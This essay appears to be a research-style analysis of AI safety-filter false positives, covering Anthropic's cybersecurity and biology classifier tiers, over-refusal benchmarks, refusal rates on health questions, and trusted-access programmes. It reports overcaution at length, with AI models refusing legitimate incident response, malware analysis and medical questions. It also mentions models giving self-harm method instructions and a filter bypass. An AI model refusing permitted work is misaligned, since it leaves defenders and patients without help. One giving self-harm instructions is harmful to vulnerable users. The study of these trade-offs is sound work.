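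This argument and Anthropic's are partly about different requests. Anthropic worries about abilities that no other public model has. Moussouris is talking about ordinary tasks near the filter's boundary, for which open-weight models are good enough substitutes. Blocking these tasks prevents little harm in itself, so it is worthwhile only if it also catches dangerous requests that look similar. Settling this would require knowing how many dangerous requests the margin caught and how many hours defenders lost, and neither side has published those numbers. Still, the July tightening looks harder to defend than the original margin, because Anthropic had examined the bypass that prompted it and found no unusual capability.

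### Four categories of cybersecurity work

After the redeployment, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. It sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing or debugging malware, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), developing exploits, moving between machines inside a network | Block until Anthropic can restrict access to people it knows to be legitimate |
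| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, patching, log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering | Allow, although the safety margin may cause some false positives |

The prohibited category includes some routine defensive work, such as testing whether an attack can evade antivirus software. Anthropic blocks this work because it helps attackers far more than it helps defenders. For high-risk dual use, Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate and harmful requests differ in who is asking and with what authorisation, which the text doesn't reliably show. For finding vulnerabilities, it intends to block only the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't find. That follows the cost-weighted rule closely,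 since only those discoveries give an attacker something new.

Hugging Face's responders needed log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering. All three are on the benign list, yet Fable and Opus refused a large part of that work in the same month.

The safety margin most likely explains Fable's part in this. Anthropic's list describes what the classifiers are intended to do, and adds that any blocks of benign work are probably false positives from the margin. Because a request has to look clearly safe to pass, a log of 17,000 attacker actions can't. The classifier also scores text, which may not show which of the listed activities the user is doing. For example, "malware reverse engineering" is benign and "malware debugging" is prohibited, but both can begin with the same file and a question about what it does. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation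 with Fable models* confirms that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so material that the user didn't write can trigger a block.

The model's own training may have caused some of the refusals, and a list of what the classifiers should do doesn't cover those. The margin that Anthropic widened for Fable also doesn't explain the refusals from Opus, which had different filters. One incident can't show how often this happens, since Fable may have helped dozens of other response teams in July without anyone writing about it.

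The incident shows that being on the benign list didn't guarantee an answer, even for a well-known company doing exactly the work described. It would have been a mistake for a security team to plan on using Fable during a breach just because the list covered its work. A false-block rate for each category would be much more useful to such a team than the list alone. Anthropic is well placed to estimate these rates because it keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to identify false positives.

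### Rewriting the biology rules

In biology, Anthropic changed the written rules as well as the classifier. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) explains that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and that legitimate and dangerous research can look alike. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the germ it protects against. People who want a weapon can disguise their work as ordinary research, and misuse could be catastrophic. Building a more precise filter before the launch would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

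When a student asked about cell division in June and got an answer from Opus, the classifier was therefore applying a rule that covered nearly all of biology, not misjudging the question. Moving the threshold is a poor way to fix a rule that broad. Anthropic instead rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

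Part of the 85% fall could come from a higher threshold. Anthropic reports checking that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no rate. Most of the fall probably comes from better classification, though. Everyday health questions don't much resemble weapons research, so a classifier trained to separate them should be able to do so without missing much more abuse.

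The update helps least with questions close to the boundary. It allows questions about interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms, but requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including those in toxicology, still fall back to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. A question about how many iron tablets would kill a toddler is close to the boundary because it concerns both everyday health and toxicology.

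### November and December 2026

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean the filter improved rather than just becoming more permissive.

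If nearly all blocks fell into those two areas, the percentages imply that cybersecurity accounted for about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks and still accounts for about two-thirds of Fable 5.2's. It is unclear how much incident responders have benefited, because the easiest false blocks to remove are those that look least like attacks, such as Suiche's requests for secure code. These could account for almost all of the 60% fall.

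Anthropic still expects the cybersecurity filter to make more mistakes than the others. On its help page, it tells users to expect "high fallback rates" there, even though Fable can assist with routine security tasks. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and model-development classifiers stop before any output, because it says its false-positive rates are lowest in those areas as of September. It doesn't charge for requests that the cybersecurity classifier stops before any output. Anthropic also warns that switching back from Opus to Fable may trigger the filter again, because the original request is still in the conversation. It suggests editing the earlier message, but that doesn't help someone who needs the model to examine the attack log in that message.

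The filters on Anthropic's less capable models are narrower. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 fall back to Opus 4.8 for requests such as writing exploits or penetration testing, but not for scanning source code for flaws. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the company matches safeguards to each model's capabilities, which makes sense if weaker models help attackers less. It also says that Anthropic considers "account trust signals" to reduce false positives. These signals provide the evidence from outside the request that the worked example lacked, though an account opened during a breach won't have many.

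On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether anyone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) lists "pausing model launches" among the voluntary safety practices that the essay describes. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment.

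In June, Anthropic chose to release Fable with a crude biology filter rather than delay it until a better filter was ready. Pausing a launch prevents both misuse of the new model and wrongful refusals by its filter, but it also keeps legitimate users from benefiting from the model.

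## Which urgent requests AI systems refuse

Anthropic's figures combine all of its users, and the worked example's figure of 59% of emergencies blocked is invented, so measured rates for urgent requests have to come from outside researchers. They have tested security work fairly well. In medicine, they have mostly checked whether a model's answers are right, rather than whether someone in an emergency gets an answer at all.

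### Tests built on harmless prompts

When a model refuses a harmless request, researchers call it over-refusal. The two standard tests for over-refusal date from 2024. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are dangerous. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, is much larger. According to *DDOR* (2026), the OR-Bench team had a language model write harmful prompts, rewrote them to be harmless but still seem harmful, and filtered the results with several models, leaving 80,000 prompts in ten categories.

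Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models on both harmless and harmful prompts. The share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model refused ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%. Models that refused more harmless prompts were no better at avoiding harmful answers (correlation −0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, had the highest refusal rate but gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the harmful prompts.

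Neither test sorts its prompts by urgency. One OR-Bench prompt that Llama-3-8B refused was a request for help with a website for "debatable content", which could wait a day without harming anyone. Some of OR-Bench's 80,000 prompts may be urgent, but a model's average refusal rate wouldn't show how it treated them.

Later tests mostly cover new subjects or use new formats. CyberSecEval 2 uses synthetic challenges to count false refusals in security. *AOR-Bench* (2026) uses recordings in which the spoken request sounds harmful until the listener considers the background noise. Developers still use the original tests. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026) reports a single over-refusal score, the average of a model's rates on 962 OR-Bench prompts and 214 XSTest prompts.

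### Student defenders under live attack

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied requests much closer to real emergencies. Its prompts came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which US student teams defend working computer systems while professional hackers attack them. The study covered 2,390 exchanges, each with one prompt and one answer, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. The competition had authorised all of this work, so the researchers treated every refusal as a false block.

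The models refused 291 of the requests (12.2%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Refusal rates varied more between tasks than between models.

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (changing settings to make a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

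Incident response is the category closest to an emergency request, and the models refused nearly one in five of those prompts. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a post about the study, says the models seemed somewhat more likely to help when students described damage already happening, but not if the prompt also contained attack vocabulary or a statement of authority. The post gives no figures for this.

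#### Attack vocabulary

The researchers listed eleven words that are common in attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "bypass". The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained one of these words and 11.2% of the rest.

Keywords predict refusals poorly, even though the pattern looks like keyword matching. Campbell and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which prompts the models had refused, and scored them by AUC, the chance that a program ranks a random refused prompt above a random answered one. Random guessing scores 0.5. A program that used only the presence of attack words or a statement of authority scored 0.572, while one that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's overall meaning, scored 0.827.

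Both results can be true because the listed words were rare. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained one, and that those prompts account for about 36 of the 291 refusals. Nearly nine in ten refused prompts therefore contained no listed word. Refused prompts also tended to resemble each other. On average, the models refused 33% of the ten prompts closest in meaning to a refused prompt, compared with 12% of the ten closest to an answered one. Replacing "exploit" with a milder word might not have helped a student much, because the student would still have been asking for something close in meaning to an attack.

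#### Statements of authority

Some students told the models that they were on the defending team or that the exercise was authorised. The models refused 21.8% of prompts with such a statement and 11.6% of prompts without one.

This comparison alone doesn't show that the statement increased refusals, because students may have mentioned their authority mainly when they wanted something risky. Campbell and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite the prompts without the statement, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Because the tasks stayed the same, this is the study's best evidence that the statement itself increased refusals. One plausible reason is that attackers make the same claim, which also makes it weak evidence of authority.

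The evidence is limited. The overall rates imply that about 135 prompts included a statement of authority and that rewriting reduced refusals among them from about 29 to about 19. The researchers describe rewriting refused prompts but do not report resending them unchanged for comparison. Some of the improvement may be chance, because a model that refuses a borderline request once may answer it the next time. The rewriting could also change more than the statement of authority. In the published example, a tool meant "to train our cyber athletes" became one "to enhance our skills".

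The label for stating authority was also loose. It applied to any prompt containing a phrase such as "our network" or "competition", which many people would write without claiming authority. The models refused 50% of prompts with both an attack word and a statement of authority. This is the study's most striking figure, but by the same calculation, that group contained only about ten prompts.

#### How the study counted refusals

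A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list. The list included explicit refusals, such as "I can't help", and warnings, such as "potentially malicious" or "could be used for". A good analysis of a suspicious file is likely to call it potentially malicious, so the 34.3% refusal rate for malware analysis may include some answers that helped. The same flaw could make a prompt's meaning look like a better predictor of refusal than it is, because the prompt's subject helps to predict which warnings the answer will contain.

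Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The program counted 50% of them as refusals and the reviewers counted 35%, with agreement on 80%. These figures imply that the reviewers confirmed about 65 of the 100 answers the program had flagged and found five refusals among the 100 it hadn't. The sample must have contained a far higher share of flagged answers than the full data, where the program flagged only 12%. With the same error rates, the program would have wrongly counted about 100 refusals in the full data and missed about 100 others. The overall rate of 12.2% could therefore be about right, even if the rates for particular tasks are quite inaccurate. This means the check doesn't quite support the conclusion by Campbell and colleagues that their published rates are upper limits.

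It is also unclear what the 12.2% includes. The paper says it combines outright refusals with evasive and vaguely worded answers, while Campbell writes that 12.2% were outright refusals and that vague answers were additional.

The 0% for log analysis is partly a result of how the prompts were sorted. A program put each prompt in the first category whose keywords it matched, and log analysis came last, so a log question that mentioned malware, a breach or a password went into another category. The 0% therefore applies to log questions with little sign of an attack. Hugging Face's responders could not have relied on it, because their log was full of attack commands.

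Not every prompt was urgent or defensive. For example, the cyber-athletes prompt asked for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application in a network, for use in a try-out.

The study is good evidence that 2024 models refused a substantial share of legitimate security requests, and a larger share of those that resembled attacks. It is weaker evidence for any particular percentage, and provides little evidence about the models sold now. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review from July, calls the evidence on the practical effect narrow and adds that Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't establish that commercial models generally fail incident responders.

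### Security tests of 2026 models

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested current models on both cyberattack and defense. The attack tasks were the 39 hacking challenges in Cybench. The defense tasks came from a training exercise by Splunk, which makes software for searching logs. In the exercise, an investigator answers 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection at a fictional company. Each model attempted both sets of tasks three times.

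| Model | Hacking attempts refused | Investigation attempts with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 of 117 | 5 of 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 of 117 | 0 of 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 of 117 | 0 of 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 of 117 | 0 of 93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 117 | 0 of 93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 117 | 2 of 93 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 of 117 | 0 of 93 |

These results are much better for defenders than those of the competition study. Fable refused every hacking challenge before taking any steps, but it helped with nearly all of the investigation and earned 88% of the points. It refused five times during the investigation, or once or twice in each pass through the 31 questions, and could still earn points if a later attempt succeeded.

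Hugging Face's responders fared much worse in the same month, and what they had to submit probably explains much of the difference. They had to submit the attack code itself, while the model in the exercise searched a database of logs to answer specific questions. Splunk published the exercise in 2017, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 each earned about half of the points without seeing any logs. Models may also be less likely to refuse to help with a familiar exercise than with a new breach, although Fable earned only 15% of the points without the logs and still refused little.

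*MobileCybench* (September 2026) tested whether AI agents could find security flaws and demonstrate them with a working attack. The provider's filters stopped 25% of runs with Opus 4.8 and 42% with Opus 5. They stopped none with GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though Sol had refused 91% of the hacking attempts in the other study. A model's refusal rate therefore also depends on the task, the software around the model and the user's account. After Kassianik and colleagues' account passed one of OpenAI's verification checks around 20 July, Sol's success rate on Cybench rose from 9% to 87%, though they warn that other things may have changed between the two runs.

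Searching for new flaws is rarely an emergency, so the *MobileCybench* rates don't apply directly to incident response. They are still relevant when a responder has to reproduce an exploit to learn what it could reach.

### Ordinary health questions

The best figures for medicine come from Fable 5's first weeks, when its biology filter was broadest. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues typed 500 common health questions into Fable between 9 and 12 June (*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, 2026). The filter sent 243 of them (48.6%) to Opus 4.8 before any answer appeared. Another 21 answers stopped partway with a safety notice, and Fable completed the remaining 236.

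Opus probably answered most of the requests sent to it. The study didn't record whether it did, but in a separate test Opus refused at most 0.4% of the questions in each of four medical question sets. The 21 interrupted answers are more worrying, because someone following first-aid instructions could act on the first half and never see the warning in the second.

The filter rerouted only one of 55 questions about diagnosis or treatment, compared with 50% of questions about what a disease is and 63% of those about how serious it is or how it will progress. This is mildly reassuring, since people in an emergency mostly want to know what to do. But the one diagnosis or treatment question it rerouted, "How do I know if my shortness of breath is serious?", could well be urgent. The filter was also inconsistent. It rerouted a question about whether low blood pressure can cause blue lips but let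 through the same question about high blood pressure.

The researchers marked 73 of the 500 prompts as sensitive because they concerned emergencies, reproduction, children or mental health. The article gives no separate rate for emergencies, but its supplement labels every prompt, so readers could calculate one. The number would be small and would apply to a filter that Anthropic has since replaced.

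Another company's model would often have answered the questions that Fable rerouted. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 90% of them. It declined 19% of all 500 questions, but most of those were questions that Fable had not rerouted.

#### The same filter without a fallback

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports the separate test, which accessed the models through the API, the connection that developers use to build their own products. Fable's refusals there led to no answer, and none of the 1,945 refused items across the whole study showed any sign of a switch to Opus. When Fable refused a request, a health app built on it would have left the user without an answer unless the developer had arranged a backup.

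| Text question set | Fable 5 refused | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 refused |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical licensing exam) | 17.4% | 0–0.4% |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 20.0% | 0% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams) | 12.4% | 0–0.3% |
| RareBench (diagnosing rare diseases) | 99.4% | 0% |

The licensing exam shows the same pattern as the consumer questions. The published shares imply that Fable refused about 30% of the questions in the basic-science part and 3% of those in the clinical part, which covers treating patients.

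When Fable refused to diagnose a rare disease from a list of symptoms, rewording the request did little to help. Okonkwo and colleagues replaced their original prompt, which addressed the model as a specialist's aid, with a plain question about a patient, and Fable still refused 91% of the cases it had refused before. A doctor in a hurry would probably try rewording first, which would usually waste time.

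#### The filter or the model

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) separated refusals by the provider's filter from refusals by the model itself. It tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that operates it on 61 legitimate research tasks from published biology. One task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%, and the filter caused most of the refusals in most combinations. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the tasks and the model declined another 4%. The model never saw the tasks that the filter blocked, so it might have declined some of those too.

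The study also included 46 tasks with a hidden danger, such as a request to produce a protein that turns out to be a toxin when one opens the attached file. Most combinations refused these less often than the legitimate tasks. This is partly due to the study's design, which put many alarming terms in the legitimate tasks and kept them out of the dangerous ones. Emergency requests have the same disadvantage as the legitimate tasks because their alarming content is explicit.

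None of these research tasks was urgent, and all three sets of results predate the August update to Fable's biology filter. The filter should now refuse everyday health questions much less often, but it still rerouted toxicology requests after the update.

### Poisoning, self-harm, violence and chemical exposure

Little of the evidence measures refusal in the most serious personal emergencies. None of the three biology and health studies reports a refusal rate for poisoning or overdose. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) covers both, but treats the questions as abuse. It has ten categories of 110 queries, including covert poisoning and advice on lethal doses, and counts a refusal as adequate if it prevents the harm and explains why. This is a sensible way to measure missed abuse, but a model would score very well if it refused every question about lethal doses and explained why,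 even though it would also be refusing the parent with the iron tablets.

Other medical studies measure wrong advice. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors judged 888 answers from four chatbots and found between 5% and 13% of each chatbot's answers unsafe. The review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology* is more positive about AI advice on poisoning, and reports that readers often couldn't tell ChatGPT's explanations from those of clinical toxicologists. Neither result shows how often chatbots refuse, but both affect how much a refusal matters, since a refusal with a poison centre's phone number is better than a wrong answer.

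With self-harm, researchers have also found many cases of the opposite failure, in which models answer requests they should not. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) tested models on more than 2,000 messages in six categories of mental health crisis and rated the replies from harmful to fully appropriate. Many people in a crisis ask about methods without saying that they are in crisis. The models often answered such questions neutrally or even with instructions, and *Between Help and Harm* singles out grok-4-fast for following a brief "be careful" with steps the user could carry out. Loosening filters on these questions to help more people in genuine emergencies would risk producing more of these harmful answers.

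A hotline number is harder to classify. It may be the best reply for a person thinking about suicide, but someone whose friend has just taken an overdose needs an ambulance or a poison centre, and needs to know what to tell them. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) puts 30 questions about suicide to a therapy chatbot and counts hotline replies separately from direct answers, referrals to a friend or professional, and errors. A reply can count as a direct answer even if it withholds details, as when the chatbot is asked which poison most often leads to death and names pesticides in general but not specific ones. The same categories would suit questions from bystanders, for whom a hotline number alone is more often the wrong reply.

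*A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* gives an example concerning domestic violence that a count of refusals would miss because the model answered the question. Participants asked whether a toxic partner can be nice for a long time, and the model replied that such relationships can change if both partners are committed and communicate openly. The participants objected that it had failed to recognise possible abuse. The answer could have persuaded someone in danger to stay.

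There is only indirect evidence that AI systems refuse urgent questions about chemical exposure. A worker who has breathed in an unknown gas may have to name dangerous substances and ask what happens when they mix, and the filters on Fable screen for chemistry as well as biology. A false block is therefore plausible, but this evidence doesn't show how often one happens.

### Do newer models refuse less?

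In Anthropic's own tests, the August update and Fable 5.2 both blocked fewer requests, but the tests compared versions of one product whose first filter was exceptionally broad.

In most comparisons between models, however, the newer one refused more. GPT-5.5 refused 6% of the hacking attempts, while its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 91%. Opus 5 was blocked more often than Opus 4.8 in *MobileCybench*, and Fable 5 refused medical questions that earlier Claude models had answered. Among older open-weight models, Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal behavior barely changed between generations. On one set of prompts, Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, from 6.6% for Llama 2 to 8.6% for Llama 3.1, while Qwen's stayed low throughout.

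The most likely explanation for the commercial models is that companies put stricter filters on their most capable systems and relax those filters as they improve. GPT-5.6 fits this explanation, since Luna, one of its smaller versions, refused far fewer hacking attempts than Sol. The newest model may therefore be the wrong one to try first during a breach. GPT-5.5 solved 94% of the hacking challenges that Fable refused to start, and it did not refuse any of the investigation work.

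## Why saying "this is an emergency" proves little, and what proves more

The hospital technician could tell the AI system that the hospital is under attack and that the script is running on a server with patient records. That statement is evidence from outside the malware, and Bayes' rule shows how much it should raise the probability that the emergency is real.

The earlier example had 10 emergencies and 1,000 abusive requests in a million, or odds of 1:100. Suppose 90% of people in a genuine emergency say so, and 5% of abusers falsely claim to be in one. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18, so the claim raises the odds of an emergency to 18:100. Nine people in an emergency and 50 abusers make the claim, so about 15% of the claims are true. Full help is then justified if failing someone in an emergency is more than 5.6 times as bad as helping an abuser, down from 100 times without the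 claim.

It wouldn't last, because the 5% depends on abusers gaining nothing by lying. If a filter started letting through requests that mention an emergency, abusers would notice and mention one too.

| Abusers who claim an emergency | Likelihood ratio | Odds of emergency to abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 1:5.6 |
| 30% | 3 | 1:33 |
| 90% | 1 | 1:100 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 1:111 |

In the last row, claiming an emergency makes someone slightly less likely to be a real victim, because every attacker makes the claim and some real victims forget to. A similar effect may explain why stating authorisation raised refusals in Campbell and colleagues' study.

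A filter that favours requests claiming an emergency also penalises people who don't make the claim. If 5% of abusers lie, one emergency and 950 abusive requests arrive without it. When a panicking technician pastes in the file and types only "what is this", the filter would therefore put the odds of a real emergency at 1:950. Asking for a more detailed story helps little, since any language model can write a convincing account of a hospital emergency.

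### When a signal is worth believing

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) is the standard account of when an employer should believe what applicants convey about themselves. In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but y units of it cost a less productive worker y and a more productive worker only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else.

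Getting the education raises a worker's pay by 1. It costs the less productive worker y*, so that worker won't get it if y* is above 1. It costs the more productive worker y*/2, so that worker will get it if y* is below 2. Any requirement y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. If education cost both groups the same, no requirement would separate them, because either everyone would meet it or nobody would.

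A filter can use a signal to separate real responders from impostors completely if getting the answer is worth the trouble of sending the signal for a responder but not for an impostor. Typing a sentence is no trouble for either. Charging money would be awkward, since a ransomware gang can often pay more than a small clinic can.

Requiring people to wait is worse. A two-day wait hardly bothers somebody who has been planning a poisoning for a month, but it makes the answer useless to a parent whose child has just swallowed pills. A slow check works much better before an emergency, when an honest responder has an afternoon to spare for the paperwork. An impostor would still need a false identity or have to give a real one that the police could trace.

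A claim also proves more when the person making it could be punished for lying. A security company with verified access could lose that access if caught, while someone with a new, anonymous account has nothing to lose. Break-glass access, an override that the user must justify later, relies on the same threat.

### A checked credential

Suppose that 30% of genuine responders hold a verified credential, and that 0.03% of abusive requests come with one. The likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.0003 = 1,000, so a credential raises the odds that a request is genuine from 1:100 to 10:1. A million requests would include, on average, three emergencies with a credential and 0.3 abusive requests with one. Full help is then right unless helping an abuser is more than 10 times as bad as failing someone in an emergency.

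This result depends heavily on the 0.03%. If the credential came with 0.3% of abusive requests, the odds would be even, and at 3% they would be 1:10. One thief could cause such an increase, because sending 30 abusive requests from a stolen account is as easy as sending one. Theft is also most likely during a breach, when the intruder may already have the victim's passwords and access keys, so a request from the victim's verified account might come from the intruder. Those who issue credentials therefore have to check how members protect their accounts as well as who they are.

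The other seven emergencies have no credential. They arrive alongside nearly all of the 1,000 abusive requests, so the odds that a request without a credential is a real emergency are only slightly worse, falling from 1:100 to about 1:143. By this calculation, the right decision changes only if the provider thinks refusing a real emergency is between 100 and 143 times as bad as helping an abuser.

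But the harm grows as the programme succeeds. If 90% of genuine responders had the credential, the odds that someone without it was genuine would be 1:1,000, and a filter that used this evidence would rate their requests as more likely to be abuse than it did before the programme existed. A provider may also feel less pressure to fix its general filter once the security companies that complained most have separate access.

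### Emergency data requests

Technology companies already face this problem when police ask for users' data. US law allows a company to disclose data without a court order if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. The exception exists because getting a court order could take too long in an emergency such as a child's kidnapping. The police send an emergency data request, and the company chooses whether to comply.

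In March 2022 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that hackers were impersonating police to make emergency requests for user data. Discord, a chat service, told Krebs that it had answered one such request after confirming that the police account was genuine, and only later learned that a criminal had taken the account over. The next day, Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given impostors customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in mid-2021. In April it reported that criminals had used data from fraudulent requests to harass and sexually extort people, including children. Two men later pleaded guilty in a related US case. One of them had posed as a Bangladeshi police officer to a social media company in 2022.

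At the time, the companies complied with most requests. According to transparency report figures cited by Bloomberg, Apple received 1,162 emergency requests in the second half of 2020 and provided data for 93% of them. Meta received 21,700 in the first half of 2021 and provided at least some data for 77%. Verizon later counted more than 36,000 in the second half of 2023. These counts have the same weakness as an AI provider's flag rate, because they include any fake request that fooled the company as an emergency it helped with.

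A high rate of compliance may still have been reasonable. If one request in 100 came from an impostor, the odds that a given request was genuine would be 99:1, almost the reverse of the odds in the AI example. Police officers also have a known employer and a supervisor whom the company can telephone, and a frightened parent does not.

The fraud continued, and in November 2024 the FBI warned companies that posts about fraudulent emergency requests had increased on criminal forums and that criminals were using government email accounts they had hacked. It said they exploit the urgency to make companies skip the usual checks, and it advised staff to examine each request critically. Krebs found one seller charging $1,000 to $3,000 per successful request. Paying that much is a bigger obstacle than typing a sentence, but it only deters people who value the data at less than the price.

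Several checks have become more common since 2022. Some companies now take requests through a portal run by Kodex, a firm that verifies police users and pools what its clients know about them. Kodex told Krebs in 2024 that it had handled 1,597 emergency requests in a year and that 485 of them (30%) had failed a second round of verification. Some of the 485 probably came from real officers with poor paperwork, so 30% isn't the share of impostors. Kodex also rates officers by their record, so someone who has sent valid requests for years scores higher than someone sending a first one. That makes sense statistically, but it puts a rural officer with a first kidnapping case at a disadvantage. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation of 2023 provides for a dedicated system to carry orders between authorities and companies, and gives companies eight hours to respond in an emergency.

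The Discord case is the most useful one for AI companies because Discord's check worked as designed and an impostor still passed it using a genuine credential.

### Trusted access in 2026

The closest equivalent for AI systems is trusted access, which Anthropic and OpenAI both offer for cybersecurity work on certain models. The table compares their tiers for defenders, using the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and in OpenAI's overview of Daybreak (formerly Trusted Access for Cyber). Both tiers cover incident response and malware analysis, which Hugging Face's responders were doing in July.

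| | Anthropic: Defense Access | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals on a paid plan | Organisations, governments, and individual adults on an eligible paid plan |
| Models with looser filters | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Approval doesn't include zero data retention |
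| Time to approval | Target of two days | No published target |

Individuals have to show Anthropic a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply a business registration number and confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys and will require phishing-resistant authentication. These rules make sense if the credential's value depends on keeping that 0.03% low.

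OpenAI is stricter with individuals. According to its setup instructions, an individual applicant must register a physical security key, turn off password sign-in, save recovery keys and then verify their identity, and even then approval isn't guaranteed.

The Blue column leaves out the newest OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. These keep their standard filters unless the organisation also has Daybreak Red, a higher tier for work such as penetration testing, which individuals can't apply for. A responder with only Blue access therefore has to know which older model to pick. Anthropic's programme includes its newest Mythos model but not Fable, so a member can switch to Mythos if Fable blocks a request. In version 5, the two had the same underlying model.

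Anthropic's higher tiers take longer. Red Team Access has a target of two weeks, which Anthropic is currently missing because of demand. Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids, has no target, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. OpenAI's most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval in addition to Daybreak Red. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported on 5 November that OpenAI would offer the model to only a few approved customers at first.

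Anthropic wants to keep members' data so that it can look for misuse. In Spence's terms this is a good requirement, because an honest user gives up some privacy while an attacker leaves evidence. But it is a serious obstacle for a hospital whose logs contain patient records. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can join without having their data retained. Anthropic is also phasing in *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, which would store the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls.

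Biology has a separate programme, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology filters. Cybersecurity approval doesn't change the biology filters, so a hospital that wanted help with both a ransomware attack and a toxicology question might need both approvals.

#### Changes since July

When Hugging Face was breached, Anthropic's programme had a single level of access. Its help page at the time, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, covered neither Fable nor Mythos and set a target of two business days. On 21 August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to expand the programme. The three tiers followed in early October, when Claims Journal reported the expansion in *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful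 AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

The target waiting time had risen to seven business days for every tier in an early October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page. Anthropic has since cut it to two days for Defense Access. In the same version, Anthropic warned that filters on the generally available models might interrupt malware analysis, and told affected professionals to apply. In July, it had listed malware reverse engineering among the benign uses that Fable's filter should allow. A defender could reasonably read this as a shift from fixing the false blocks towards asking the people affected to verify themselves.

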